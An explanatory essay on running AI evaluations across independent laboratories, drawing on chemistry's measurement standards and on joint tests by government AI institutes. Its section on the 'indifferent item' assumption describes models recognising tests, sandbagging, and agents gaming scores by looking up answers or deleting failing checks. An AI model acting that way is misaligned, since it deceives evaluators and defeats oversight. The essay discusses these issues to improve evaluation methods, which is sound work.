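# Testing AI systems across independent laboratories when the system may recognise the test

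## What testing across several laboratories is meant to establish

Interlaboratory testing is meant to show how much of a test result comes from the item tested and how much from the laboratory. Several laboratories test the same item under agreed instructions, and a coordinating body compares their results. Chemists have long used this method. When it is applied to AI, the item is an AI system and the laboratories are outside organisations that evaluate it.

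Testing across several laboratories is needed when two organisations test the same model and report different scores, because the difference may come from the model, the method or chance. In October 2024, Anthropic claimed that a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, ran the same questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. Epoch AI suspected the settings, but the cause was hard to determine because organisations that run tests often don't report their prompt or their temperature (a setting for how much randomness enters a model's answers).

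Most published results don't get even this much checking. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 of them. For 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard set of tasks), only one party had reported a score. In 181 groups of results, several organisations had reported on the same metric, and in 94 of those groups the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of the 94 differences may be noise. Readers would struggle to find out which, because 96.5% of all the results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to run the test again.

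### The terms, with an example from chemistry

The dictionary of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines an *interlaboratory comparison* as a study in which two or more laboratories test the same or similar items under conditions fixed beforehand. A coordinator plans the study, checks the items and sends them out with instructions. The laboratories test the items and report their results to the coordinator, who evaluates them. Someone then acts on the results, for instance by asking for a doubtful measurement to be repeated. A comparison meant to judge the laboratories themselves against criteria set in advance is called a proficiency test.

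Suppose ten laboratories measure the sulfur in identical samples of one compound. A chemist in one laboratory measures it five times in an afternoon on the same equipment, and the five results differ a little. The closeness of their agreement is called repeatability. Results from all ten laboratories, with different operators and equipment, will usually differ more, and the closeness of their agreement is called reproducibility. A reproducibility figure means little unless readers know what varied between the laboratories, so JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, asks for a statement of which conditions changed and which stayed the same.

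Now suppose the method fails to extract all the sulfur, which is the example of a biased method in ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), a standard since revised. All ten laboratories report too little sulfur, but their results may agree very well. To detect the error, the coordinator has to send out a reference item, which is a sample whose sulfur content is known. That known content is the accepted reference value. ISO's 2023 edition allows the value to come from scientific principles, the experimental work of a national or international organisation, or a consensus from collaborative experiments. If none of these is available, the mean of a specified population of measurements is used.

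ISO's statistical model puts the pieces into one sum. A laboratory's result *y* is

*y* = μ + δ + *B* + *e*

where μ is the true value (in practice, the accepted reference value), δ is the bias of the method, *B* is the extra bias peculiar to one laboratory, and *e* is random error. Repeated runs in one laboratory show how large *e* tends to be. Comparing laboratories brings out *B*. But δ is the same for everyone who uses the method, so it stays hidden until somebody tests an item for which μ is known.

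### What an AI evaluation consists of

The same sum applies to an AI evaluation, though more things can contribute to δ and *B* than in a sulfur analysis. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the whole pipeline as an instrument, including the inputs, the way the model is run and the grading logic. To produce a score, a test laboratory has to choose a model version, a prompt, a set of tasks, a grader and often a scaffold.

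Even keeping the model version the same across laboratories takes some care. Laboratories usually access a model over the internet, and several companies may offer the same model if its weights are freely available. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the same models scored differently depending on which company served them. Some services returned empty or cut-off answers. One never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels of effort.

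The prompt is the text that gives the model its task. Four public implementations of GPQA Diamond use four different prompts, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. But when Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one recent model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that is not statistically significant on 198 questions.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns, matters more. It lets the model work as an agent, editing files or browsing the web over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment with three models and four scaffolds, in which the choice of scaffold moved one model's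 average reward by up to 0.267 and changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last under another. However, each combination had only 15 tasks, so 0.267 amounts to four tasks, and the change in ranking could partly be luck.

Scaffolds also disagree more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. The score was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, although the plausible range for the lower score was 0.004 to 0.577.

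The laboratory then has to grade the output. A short program can check multiple-choice answers for the right letter, and for programming tasks the laboratory can run the model's code against a set of checks. Open-ended answers usually go to an automated grader, a language model whose grades can vary between runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an automated grader on exactly the same answers moved the total by about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. Grading can also miss errors that don't affect the final result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that earlier methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so could miss a huge mistake it had made on the way.

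The final score is usually a percentage of tasks, and it is less precise than it looks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one unchanged set-up with 95 tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, partly because the agent took different routes and partly because the automated grader generated new criteria each time. ISO defines the repeatability limit as the gap that two results from one laboratory should stay within 95% of the time. If the scatter here is roughly normal, that limit is about 15 points, so two laboratories that each ran this test once and reported 62% and 75% would have no grounds to dispute each other's result.

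### The four parts of the method

A shared protocol helps laboratories avoid mistaking differences in method for differences between models. It fixes the prompt, the scaffold, the tasks, the number of runs and the scoring. It also has to specify whether the test is of a model alone or of a model with its scaffold. If the question is about the model alone, the scaffold is part of the method, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends trying several scaffolds. If people will use the model and scaffold together as one product, the scaffold is part of the system under test.

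The protocol itself can be wrong, as with the sulfur, and then every laboratory that follows it will be wrong in the same direction. Reference items are meant to catch this error. For AI, they might be a model with a known ability or tendency, a transcript whose correct grade experts have already settled, or a set of tasks with established answers. They also reveal when a single laboratory has drifted from the rest.

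The people who apply a protocol need training, because two graders can read the same instruction differently and both be sure they followed it. Automated graders need an equivalent. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, switching the same grader to a "label-only" set-up lowered the total by about 4 points and changed far more individual outcomes than an unchanged rerun.

Central quality assurance is meant to catch mistakes that a laboratory can't see from inside. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) gives examples from a comparison of published results from HELM, a well-known evaluation project, with local re-runs. On one benchmark, the published run and the re-run had used the same recipe but drawn different examples. On another, the published record contained empty answers from one family of models, all marked zero, while the re-run produced real but poor answers. None of these scores would have looked unusual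 on its own. A coordinating body that sees the underlying records can find such mistakes, and it can use proficiency tests to see which laboratories are prone to them. According to IUPAC's *proficiency testing*, taking part in such a scheme is no substitute for a laboratory's own quality control, nor is quality control a substitute for taking part.

### Who tests AI systems from outside

A test laboratory is an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In everyday speech, "AI lab" usually means a company that builds models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies are developers, although they also test their own systems heavily. In late 2026 there are roughly three sorts of test laboratory.

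Some of the laboratories are government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American institute had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests, and the network has issued guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

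Non-profits do much of the testing of unreleased models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes several, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which tests for dangerous knowledge of biology. Companies also test models under contract or in partnership. The consultancy Accenture has evaluators inside Anthropic, and Scale AI builds tests with CAISSI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, each of which will look at something different. This division of labour may well be sensible, but it gives no interlaboratory comparison, because no two of them set out to measure the same thing in the same way.

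Time is also short. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, while a voluntary standard among evaluators suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. Even if a laboratory is accredited and independent, it will find it hard in four days to repeat a test often enough to learn how repeatable its own results are.

### The assumption of an indifferent item

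The definitions in ISO's 2023 edition assume that every laboratory measures an identical item by an identical procedure. Testing across laboratories also assumes that being tested does not change how the item behaves. The standard has no reason to state this second assumption, because it covers gases, liquids, powders and solid objects, which cannot recognise a test.

With AI systems, the first half is already doubtful for ordinary reasons, such as services that cut answers short, though careful checking can fix much of this. The second half is harder to fix. It can fail in three ways, any of which can shift the results at every laboratory together. In ISO's sum, that shift is part of δ, so agreement between laboratories won't reveal it.

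A developer may tune a system to a known test. This happens in training, before any laboratory sees the system, and it can be unintentional, since questions from a popular benchmark may be among the training data. Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale AI, told FedScoop for *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which is why his company kept the 600 questions of its new chemistry benchmark out of circulation. His company sells tests, but the concern is common. Such tuning is hard to confirm from scores alone. CAISI (2026) placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the model reportedly did worse in the institute's private testing than its developer's technical report suggested. Tuning to public tests would produce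 such a gap, but so would a different scaffold or a harder set of tasks.

The system may also recognise the test. Test recognition, which researchers usually call evaluation awareness, means that the system represents, in words or only internally, that it is being evaluated. Recognition harms a result only if it leads the system to change its behaviour, which is called an adaptive response. The system might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it might deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, believes that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models think nobody is watching. This is one insider's judgement, so the experimental evidence on how systems recognise and respond to tests still needs to be examined.

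A system may also exploit the scoring, getting a high mark without doing the task as intended. Epoch AI describes faulty test environments that agents could hack, and agents with web access that might find the original questions and answers online. A system can do this without recognising that it is in a test, because looking up the answer may just be the quickest way to finish the job. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of any long-term goal. That is reassuring, but a score that an agent got by looking up the answers is still wrong.

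## Writing one protocol that several laboratories can follow

If laboratories fill the gaps in a shared test plan differently, they can reach different results even when the model behaves the same way for all of them. This happened in October and November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean government institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The exercise came ahead of the first meeting of their network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They used public tests on which good models already scored highly, because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about the model. Each team recorded its settings, and their technical staff met every week.

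### An error and a choice

One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples before each question and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's run, 94.8% in the United Kingdom's and 96.4% in the United States' (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams then shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to output parsing and token limits, and after the corrections Singapore's score was 96.2%.

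Parsing is the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. If the program looks for a number after "The answer is", but the model ends with "so she has 12 left", the program finds nothing and marks a correct answer wrong. A token limit caps the length of the text (a token is a word or part of a word). If the cap is too low, the text stops before the model reaches its answer.

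Another test was SQuAD2.0, in which the model reads a passage and answers questions about it. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, so the test also shows whether the model makes things up. The score, F1, combines precision *P* (how much of the model's answer was right) and recall *R* (how much of the right answer it gave) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). This time the teams deliberately wrote different prompts.

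| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The gap on GSM8K was an error. Anyone could read the transcript to check whether the model had given the right number, and the test was not meant to measure how well the model does when a program misreads its answer or cuts it off. After the teams corrected the code, Singapore's score came within 0.2 points of the American score. The British score remained 1.6 points below the American score, and that gap needs a statistical test before anyone looks for its cause.

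On SQuAD2.0, both prompts worked as intended, but the scores measured different things. The British score shows roughly how well the model reads with little help, and the American score shows how well it reads after somebody has spent time on the prompt. To reconcile the scores, the teams would have had to agree on which of these to measure, because there was no error to fix.

It is also hard to tell which choice mattered most. The only difference the published description gives between the British and Singaporean set-ups is the four worked examples, so those may account for the 4.2-point gap between their scores. But the American team added step-by-step reasoning and detailed instructions together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to its 9.4-point lead over the British score.

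A protocol has to state the purpose of the test so that laboratories can tell whether a setting is deliberate or a mistake. For example, a token limit might cut off a model's answers. If this is unintended, the laboratory should raise the limit. But if a company wants to know what the model can do for ten cents a question, the limit is part of the test, and the laboratory should leave it alone.

### Changing one setting at a time

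In July 2025 the network ran a larger exercise, this time on agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its cybersecurity strand, in which the British institute, the European Union's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled Model E and Model F. Each task was a puzzle in which the agent had to find a hidden string of text, called a flag, by breaking a code or exploiting a flaw. Forty tasks came from Cybench, which is aimed at professionals, and 79 came from Intercode, which proved much easier.

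The laboratories began with a common baseline to make sure their set-ups were consistent. The baseline used a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running Python programs and bash commands (typed instructions to the computer). Each laboratory then varied different settings one at a time, holding the rest constant. The tests of different prompts used a temperature of 1.0 for both the variants and their baseline.

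The team fitted a hierarchical statistical model to separate the effects. It groups tasks within benchmarks and estimates the influence of all the settings together. The choice of benchmark had the largest influence. With the baseline prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Temperature was the only setting with a clear effect, and only on Model E.

As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while the number of different actions it tried rose by about 142%. Model F was much less sensitive, probably because the two models differed in two other sampling settings, top-p and top-k, which stop a model from choosing very unlikely tokens. The laboratories had limited Model F's choice at each step to the 64 most likely tokens, and to those making up 95% of the probability. Model E had no such limits,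 so at high temperatures it could choose much less likely tokens. In their closing list of findings, Seah and colleagues swap the two models and report the decline for Model F. This looks like a slip, because the detailed analyses all show the decline in Model E.

Doubling the token limit to 5 million made almost no difference to Model E, even though it had reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench. The model was mostly repeating itself. In 55% of its samples, its reasoning was nearly the same from one step to the next, and more tokens gave it more time to continue this way. To estimate the effect of smaller limits, the team rescored the completed runs, counting a success only if the agent had used fewer tokens than the smaller limit. By this estimate, both models' success rates had almost stopped rising before 1 million tokens. The method assumes that an agent with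 a smaller limit would have worked in the same way until its tokens ran out.

Uncertainty in the results fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The other five added little precision, but they did show how inconsistent the agents were. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Two laboratories could publish very different scores from the same runs if one reported the average success rate, which gives partial credit for these tasks, and the other gave full credit for any task the agent solved at least once.

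Removing the Python or bash tool had no significant effect on success, partly because Python was still installed on the machine and an agent without the Python tool could run it from bash. But without the Python tool, Model F used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode. This shows a drawback of changing one setting at a time, since a token limit that was generous with both tools might be too tight with one.

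Changing the prompt had no significant effect either, but Model E's score on Intercode fell from 67.5% to 62.0% when the team added instructions to reason through the problem. That drop is nearly as large as the error the teams found on GSM8K. Seah and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals are wide and that they tested only two new prompts and two models. A protocol writer shouldn't conclude from this result that each laboratory can word its own prompts.

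The design also had a gap for comparing laboratories. The results appear by model and benchmark, not by laboratory, so they don't show how closely the three baselines agreed. Each laboratory also varied different settings, so the exercise gives better evidence about the effects of settings than about differences between laboratories.

Some failures came from faults in the tasks or the test environment rather than from the agents. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. Another task required the agent to download a file, which worked from an ordinary web browser but not from inside the test environment. Both models failed that task all ten times. A search for telltale error messages found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. An automated scan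 also flagged failed internet access in almost every one of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few easy ones. The scan makes mistakes, and Seah and colleagues think the affected tasks could still be solved by other routes. But tasks were classed as hard because the agents usually failed them, so a broken environment may have put some of them in that group.

### Same settings, different computers

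The network's second exercise, earlier in 2025, included a simpler comparison. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, report that Singapore tested whether the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, hold up in ten languages. Japan then repeated the Japanese tests and Australia the Mandarin ones. They used the same data and test settings, but slightly different hardware and software to run the models. If settings and data match, a consistent difference between the results points to the hardware and software or to a mistake in the set-up.

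The executive summary and the methods chapter give no figure for how much the environment changed the results. Singapore ran some of its own tests three times in English and twice in Japanese, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run for the analysis. These runs tested whether the results were repeatable, but they couldn't reveal a fault in Singapore's own environment. Vij and colleagues recommend several runs in every language for future exercises.

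The exercise also showed that the same test item can mean different things in different countries. One prompt was designed to get the models to help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute judged the answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired at the start of 2016, so helping was no longer wrong. A protocol for laboratories in several countries has to specify whose law and customs the graders should apply.

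### What the protocol has to fix

These exercises suggest a list of what a protocol should cover. The network, now usually shortened to NAAIMES, added to this list in its July guidance, *Best Practice* (2026).

The protocol should begin with the exact version of the model, its quantisation and how it is hosted. Quantisation means storing the model's numbers at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run but can change its answers. Hosting matters because Epoch AI considers bugs and instabilities at the companies that serve models to be the biggest source of evaluation errors. To catch them, NAAIMES suggests running a few questions first and comparing the results with those of the developer or other published results. This will find a badly broken service, but a laboratory that looks for faults only when its score disagrees with the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer.

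The protocol should specify top-p, top-k and the level of reasoning effort as well as the temperature, because fixing the temperature alone is not enough, as Models E and F showed. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, because a service may process a question together with other users' questions, which can slightly alter the calculation. The protocol should also include the whole prompt, with any worked examples, and state which language the examples are in. In the 2024 pilot, the American team tested the model in fourteen languages but gave it examples of reasoning only in English, which may have worsened its performance in the others. The protocol should also state whether the model's safeguards are on.

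For agents, the protocol should describe the scaffold, including every tool, in as much detail as the prompt. It should also state and justify the token and attempt limits. Seah and colleagues recommend first testing a comparable model at several token limits, then setting the limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping. Their own limit of 2.5 million tokens was ample for two models that soon got stuck, but it may be too low for a model that keeps making progress over a long run.

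The protocol then has to define how a program finds the answer in the output, how graders score it, and how the laboratory combines the scores. It also needs a rule for exclusions, which the laboratories should agree on before they see any results. Otherwise one laboratory may drop a broken task while another counts it as ten failures. Smaller differences in these rules matter too. In the other strand of the 2025 exercise, which dealt with fraud and leaks of private information, graders could mark a run "NA" if a technical failure made the run impossible to judge. The team included those runs in the total when it calculated how often the models passed, but excluded them when it calculated how often human and automated graders disagreed.

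The protocol needs a rule for runs in which the system cheats, such as by searching for the answers online or deleting a check that its code has failed. A laboratory can count such a run as a failure, exclude it or run the task again, and each option gives a different score. NAAIMES recommends switching off internet access where the task doesn't need it and using a language model to scan transcripts for cheating. Switching off access everywhere would break tasks that require a file download, so the protocol should list the addresses that an agent may reach.

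The table below shows a completed protocol entry for one model and one benchmark. Rows marked "2025" follow the baseline that Seah and colleagues describe, and rows marked "added" are examples of what else the laboratories would need.

| Item | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how often the agent solves a task in a single attempt | Added |
| Model | Model E; checksum of the weights file; no quantisation | Added |
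| Hosting | The laboratory's own server; software version recorded; short trial run first | Added |
| Tasks | Intercode, 79 tasks | 2025 |
| Prompt | The baseline agent prompt | 2025 |
| Scaffold | Inspect (open-source testing software), with bash and Python tools | 2025 |
| Internet | Only the addresses on a list supplied with the tasks | Added |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7; top-p 1; no top-k limit | 2025 |
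| Limits | 2.5 million tokens per attempt; 10 attempts per task | 2025 |
| Parsing | The submitted flag must match exactly, ignoring spaces before and after it | Added |
| Scoring | Average success rate over all attempts | 2025 |
| Exclusions | The coordinating body solves every task in the test environment and repairs faulty ones before the start; after that, only it may remove a task, and it removes it for every laboratory | Added |
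| Cheating | If the agent looked up a published solution, the attempt counts as a failure; the laboratory reports how many there were | Added |
| Records | Full transcripts, code version and all settings, sent to the coordinating body | Added |

The exclusion rule would have caught both the wrong file name and the failed download. The checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and two laboratories that get the same code almost certainly have the same file. Checksums work only for models with open weights. When laboratories use a model over the internet, they have to trust the developer to serve everyone the same version, and the protocol can do little more than require them to record the version name and test dates.

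### Identical settings or best elicitation

A full protocol like this one makes every laboratory run the test in the same way, which suits a comparison of laboratories. If the results differ, there are fewer possible reasons, and the laboratories can look for an error as they did with GSM8K. If each laboratory instead tunes its own prompts and tools to get the most out of the model, its bias *B* in ISO's sum also includes the skill and patience of its engineers. A laboratory that has four days with a model will probably find less than one that has four weeks, and the gap between their results will be poor evidence about the model.

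A serious drawback of identical settings, however, is that they may suit one model and not another. In the 2025 exercise, Model E did best at temperatures of about 0.85 to 1.0 and Model F at 0.55. NAAIMES points out that when a prompt works badly for a model, evaluators learn little about what the model could do with a good one. Fixed settings are particularly risky when the test is about dangerous abilities. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will keep trying prompts until one works, so a low score from a single prompt may be falsely reassuring.

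A laboratory that tries fifty prompts during elicitation and reports the best score will partly be reporting luck. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the tasks into three sets that don't overlap. Evaluators use a handful of tasks to explore the model's behaviour, 70–80% to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. NAAIMES offers these shares as a rule of thumb, and they leave small benchmarks with few tasks for the final score. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the final score would rest on 8 to 12 of them, and one more or one fewer solved task would move it by 8 to 12 points. If the laboratories made their own splits, they would be reporting scores on different tasks. The coordinating body should therefore make a single split and withhold the final tasks until every laboratory has finished tuning.

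A compromise is to standardise how laboratories choose settings instead of the settings themselves. Seah and colleagues recommend a quick sweep on a few representative tasks to find good settings for each model before the full test. A protocol could prescribe the tasks for the sweep, the temperatures to try and the number of prompts each laboratory may write. The laboratories would then put in similar effort, though some would still be better than others at finding good settings.

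For most purposes, it seems best for each laboratory to test the system in two stages. It first runs the test with the same settings as every other laboratory, which shows whether its set-up works and how far it differs from the rest. It then tries to get the best performance it can within a stated budget, and reports that score separately with a record of everything it tried. NAAIMES would keep the scoring the same in both stages, since different marking would make the scores impossible to compare.

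When laboratories use identical settings, an unusually high or low score is a reason to look for a mistake. In the elicitation runs, by contrast, the highest score usually deserves the most weight, provided that the tasks were fresh and the model did not cheat. If one laboratory succeeds, the model can do the task, and another laboratory may have failed only because its engineers stopped too soon. The laboratories in the 2024 pilot also found it useful to report how scores varied across prompts, which shows how much a model depends on good prompting.

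### What the official guidance recommends and leaves open

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set out the network's areas of agreement in February 2026. Members agree that evaluators should state their aims beforehand, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, report uncertainty, and check the quality of results even when money is short. They agree only that the choice of settings, whether for best-case performance or expected everyday use, depends on the aim. This is sensible, but it leaves the decision to whoever writes the protocol.

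The July guidance is more practical. NAAIMES wants evaluators to keep the transcripts of both the model and any automated grader, and to record the model's hosting service and the exact code version. It tells them to begin with small trial runs and to read transcripts, especially those from failed or odd runs. If a model remarks on being tested, evaluators should report this with the results, but NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

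However, the guidance covers only existing tests, mostly of capability, that a program or another model can score. It excludes tests of agents and tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The scaffold matters most in tests of agents, although NAAIMES notes that many of the guidance's practices still apply to them. In propensity tests, such as those of whether a model would deceive its users, a model that recognises the test could easily mislead the evaluators. After the network met in Seoul, UK AISI promised further work on best practice, particularly for agents, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

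The network's guidance draws partly on an older American counterpart, AI 800-2. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the American institute, published it as a draft in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary, with three parts on choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked for comments by 31 March, including on which practices were missing and which were already well established. The network's July guidance still linked to this first public draft.

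NAAIMES takes three principles for designing a protocol from NIST: comparability, similarity to real use, and control of costs. These can conflict. Ten attempts at each task make a comparison more precise but cost ten times as much as one. A prompt that resembles real use may be a poor measure of a model's best performance. Under the guidance, evaluators should settle such conflicts according to their aims, so two laboratories with different aims could both follow it and still produce scores that can't be compared.

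Agreement between the two documents is also weaker support than it may seem. Both sets of advice may be right, but they are not independent. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes how the American institute founded the network, hosted the meeting that led to the February consensus and contributed ideas from its own work.

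The network has not settled what evaluators should put first when they lack the resources to do everything, or whether versions of a test that need fewer resources count as good practice. In a post for the network, France's institute suggests starting with light tests and asking which results would change a decision. Members also haven't agreed on how flexible a reporting template should be, or on how to test a whole AI system rather than a model alone.

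How much to publish is another open question. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the Canadian institute wants evaluators to share enough for others to understand and trust the results, but to hold back sensitive material, such as test questions about weapons or details of how to get round a model's safeguards. Published questions can also leak into training data. A group of laboratories can partly avoid this problem by sharing the full protocol privately and publishing a version without the tasks. Outsiders could then see how the laboratories ran the test, but they couldn't repeat it.

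## Reference models and other items with known properties

A laboratory can follow a shared protocol and still have an unnoticed fault in its set-up, so the coordinating body also sends out reference items. Chemists buy these from specialised producers. AI evaluators have several possible equivalents, but all have weaknesses.

### What a certificate has to cover

Suppose a chemist buys a powder certified to contain 1.20% sulfur, plus or minus 0.03. Her usual method gives 1.05%. She knows that something is wrong with her method or equipment, and she can look for the fault before she tests anything else.

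For this to work, the producer must have measured the sulfur well enough to give a value and a realistic uncertainty. The bottles must also be alike (homogeneity), because otherwise hers might contain 1.05%. The sulfur content must stay the same until she opens the bottle (stability), so producers remeasure stored bottles over time to estimate a shelf life. The value must also be traceable to a stated reference, such as an international unit, so that she can compare her results with those from another country or another year.

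These requirements come from two ISO standards. *General requirements for the competence of reference material producers* (2016) covers the producers. ISO confirmed it in 2022, so it is still current, although a draft second edition is under review. The companion standard, *Reference materials* (2024), describes how to assess homogeneity and stability and how to assign values.

The certified property can be an identity, such as the species of a sample, instead of a number. Its uncertainty is then given as a probability. A transcript could therefore have "the agent cheated" as its certified property.

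ISO also recognises properties that are defined only by a procedure. Crude fibre in food is whatever an accepted procedure measures, so results from different procedures are not comparable. A benchmark score is much the same, because a model has no score apart from a prompt, a scaffold and a grader. A certificate for a model would therefore have to specify the whole protocol.

### The candidates

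| Item | Value to assign | The same for every laboratory? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen open-weight model | Score under a stated protocol | Yes, if checksums match | The file is, but the software that runs it changes |
| Hosted model | Score on a stated date | Laboratories can't check | No |
| Labelled transcripts | Correct grade for each transcript | Yes | Until the labels leak or the grading rules change |
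| Sealed task set | Correct answers | Yes | Until the tasks leak |
| Fixed automated grader | Error rate on labelled transcripts | Yes, if its weights are open | Only if its weights are open |
| Model with planted behaviour | How often it shows the behaviour | Yes, if checksums match | The file is, but the secret may come out |

Copies of a frozen open-weight model with matching checksums are more homogeneous than any powdered reference material. But the results also depend on the computer that runs the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) dropped a tic-tac-toe test for two of their models because the models kept running out of time. In some cases the results differed significantly between more and less powerful machines.

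The frozen model must also react to faults as the systems under test do. Chemists call a similar property commutability. *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) explains that the same amount of a substance produces the same response in the reference material as in a routine sample. An old model that answers in two sentences never gets near a token limit, so it won't reveal a limit that cuts off a newer model halfway through its reasoning.

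A hosted model is a poor reference item, because the provider can change or withdraw it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers declare any uncertainty from such changes. Laboratories can still use a hosted model for a rough comparison of their set-ups if they all test it in the same week.

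Labelled transcripts test only a laboratory's grading, because the laboratory doesn't run a model. A separate standard, ISO 33406, covers reference materials with qualitative properties like these. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) scored nine models as auditors on 22 transcripts of research projects, some benign and some sabotaged. The transcripts came from only ten experiments, and leaving out a single experiment changed the estimated performance of every group of auditors. A coordinating body would therefore want a larger set before using it to rank graders.

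An automated grader is part of the measuring equipment, but laboratories can use it as a common item if it stays fixed. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) graded model answers with a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, after calibrating it on a set of reference responses. If Google withdraws that version, nobody will be able to repeat the grading exactly. An open-weight grader avoids this problem, though it may grade less well.

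### Finding one faulty installation

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a frozen model can expose a fault. A coordinating body picks an open-weight model and a test of 500 questions. It runs the test four times on each of five computers that it has checked carefully, and the average score is 62.0%. Runs on the same computer have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The computers themselves also differ slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The uncertainty of the assigned value is

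*u* = √(0.5²/5 + 1.5²/20) ≈ 0.4 points.

Four laboratories then run the test five times each. A sound laboratory's average will differ a little from 62.0% because of its computer, its random variation and the uncertainty of the assigned value. About 95% of the time, the difference should be less than

2 × √(0.4² + 0.5² + 1.5²/5) ≈ 1.9 points.

The laboratories also test a new model, whose true score nobody knows.

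| Laboratory | Reference model | Difference from 62.0% | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.6% | +0.6 | 71.4% |
| B | 61.3% | −0.7 | 70.2% |
| C | 57.1% | −4.9 | 62.3% |
| D | 62.9% | +0.9 | 70.8% |

Laboratory C's set-up is probably at fault, because C is also well outside the limit on the reference model. The coordinating body couldn't be sure from the last column alone that C was wrong, since C might have been the only laboratory to follow the protocol properly.

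C's checksum is correct, so it has the right file. The coordinating body reads C's transcripts and finds that 40 of the 500 answers stop in mid-sentence. The software that runs the model had its own length limit, which overrode the protocol's. At the usual success rate, about 25 of those 40 answers would have been right, which accounts for the missing 5 points.

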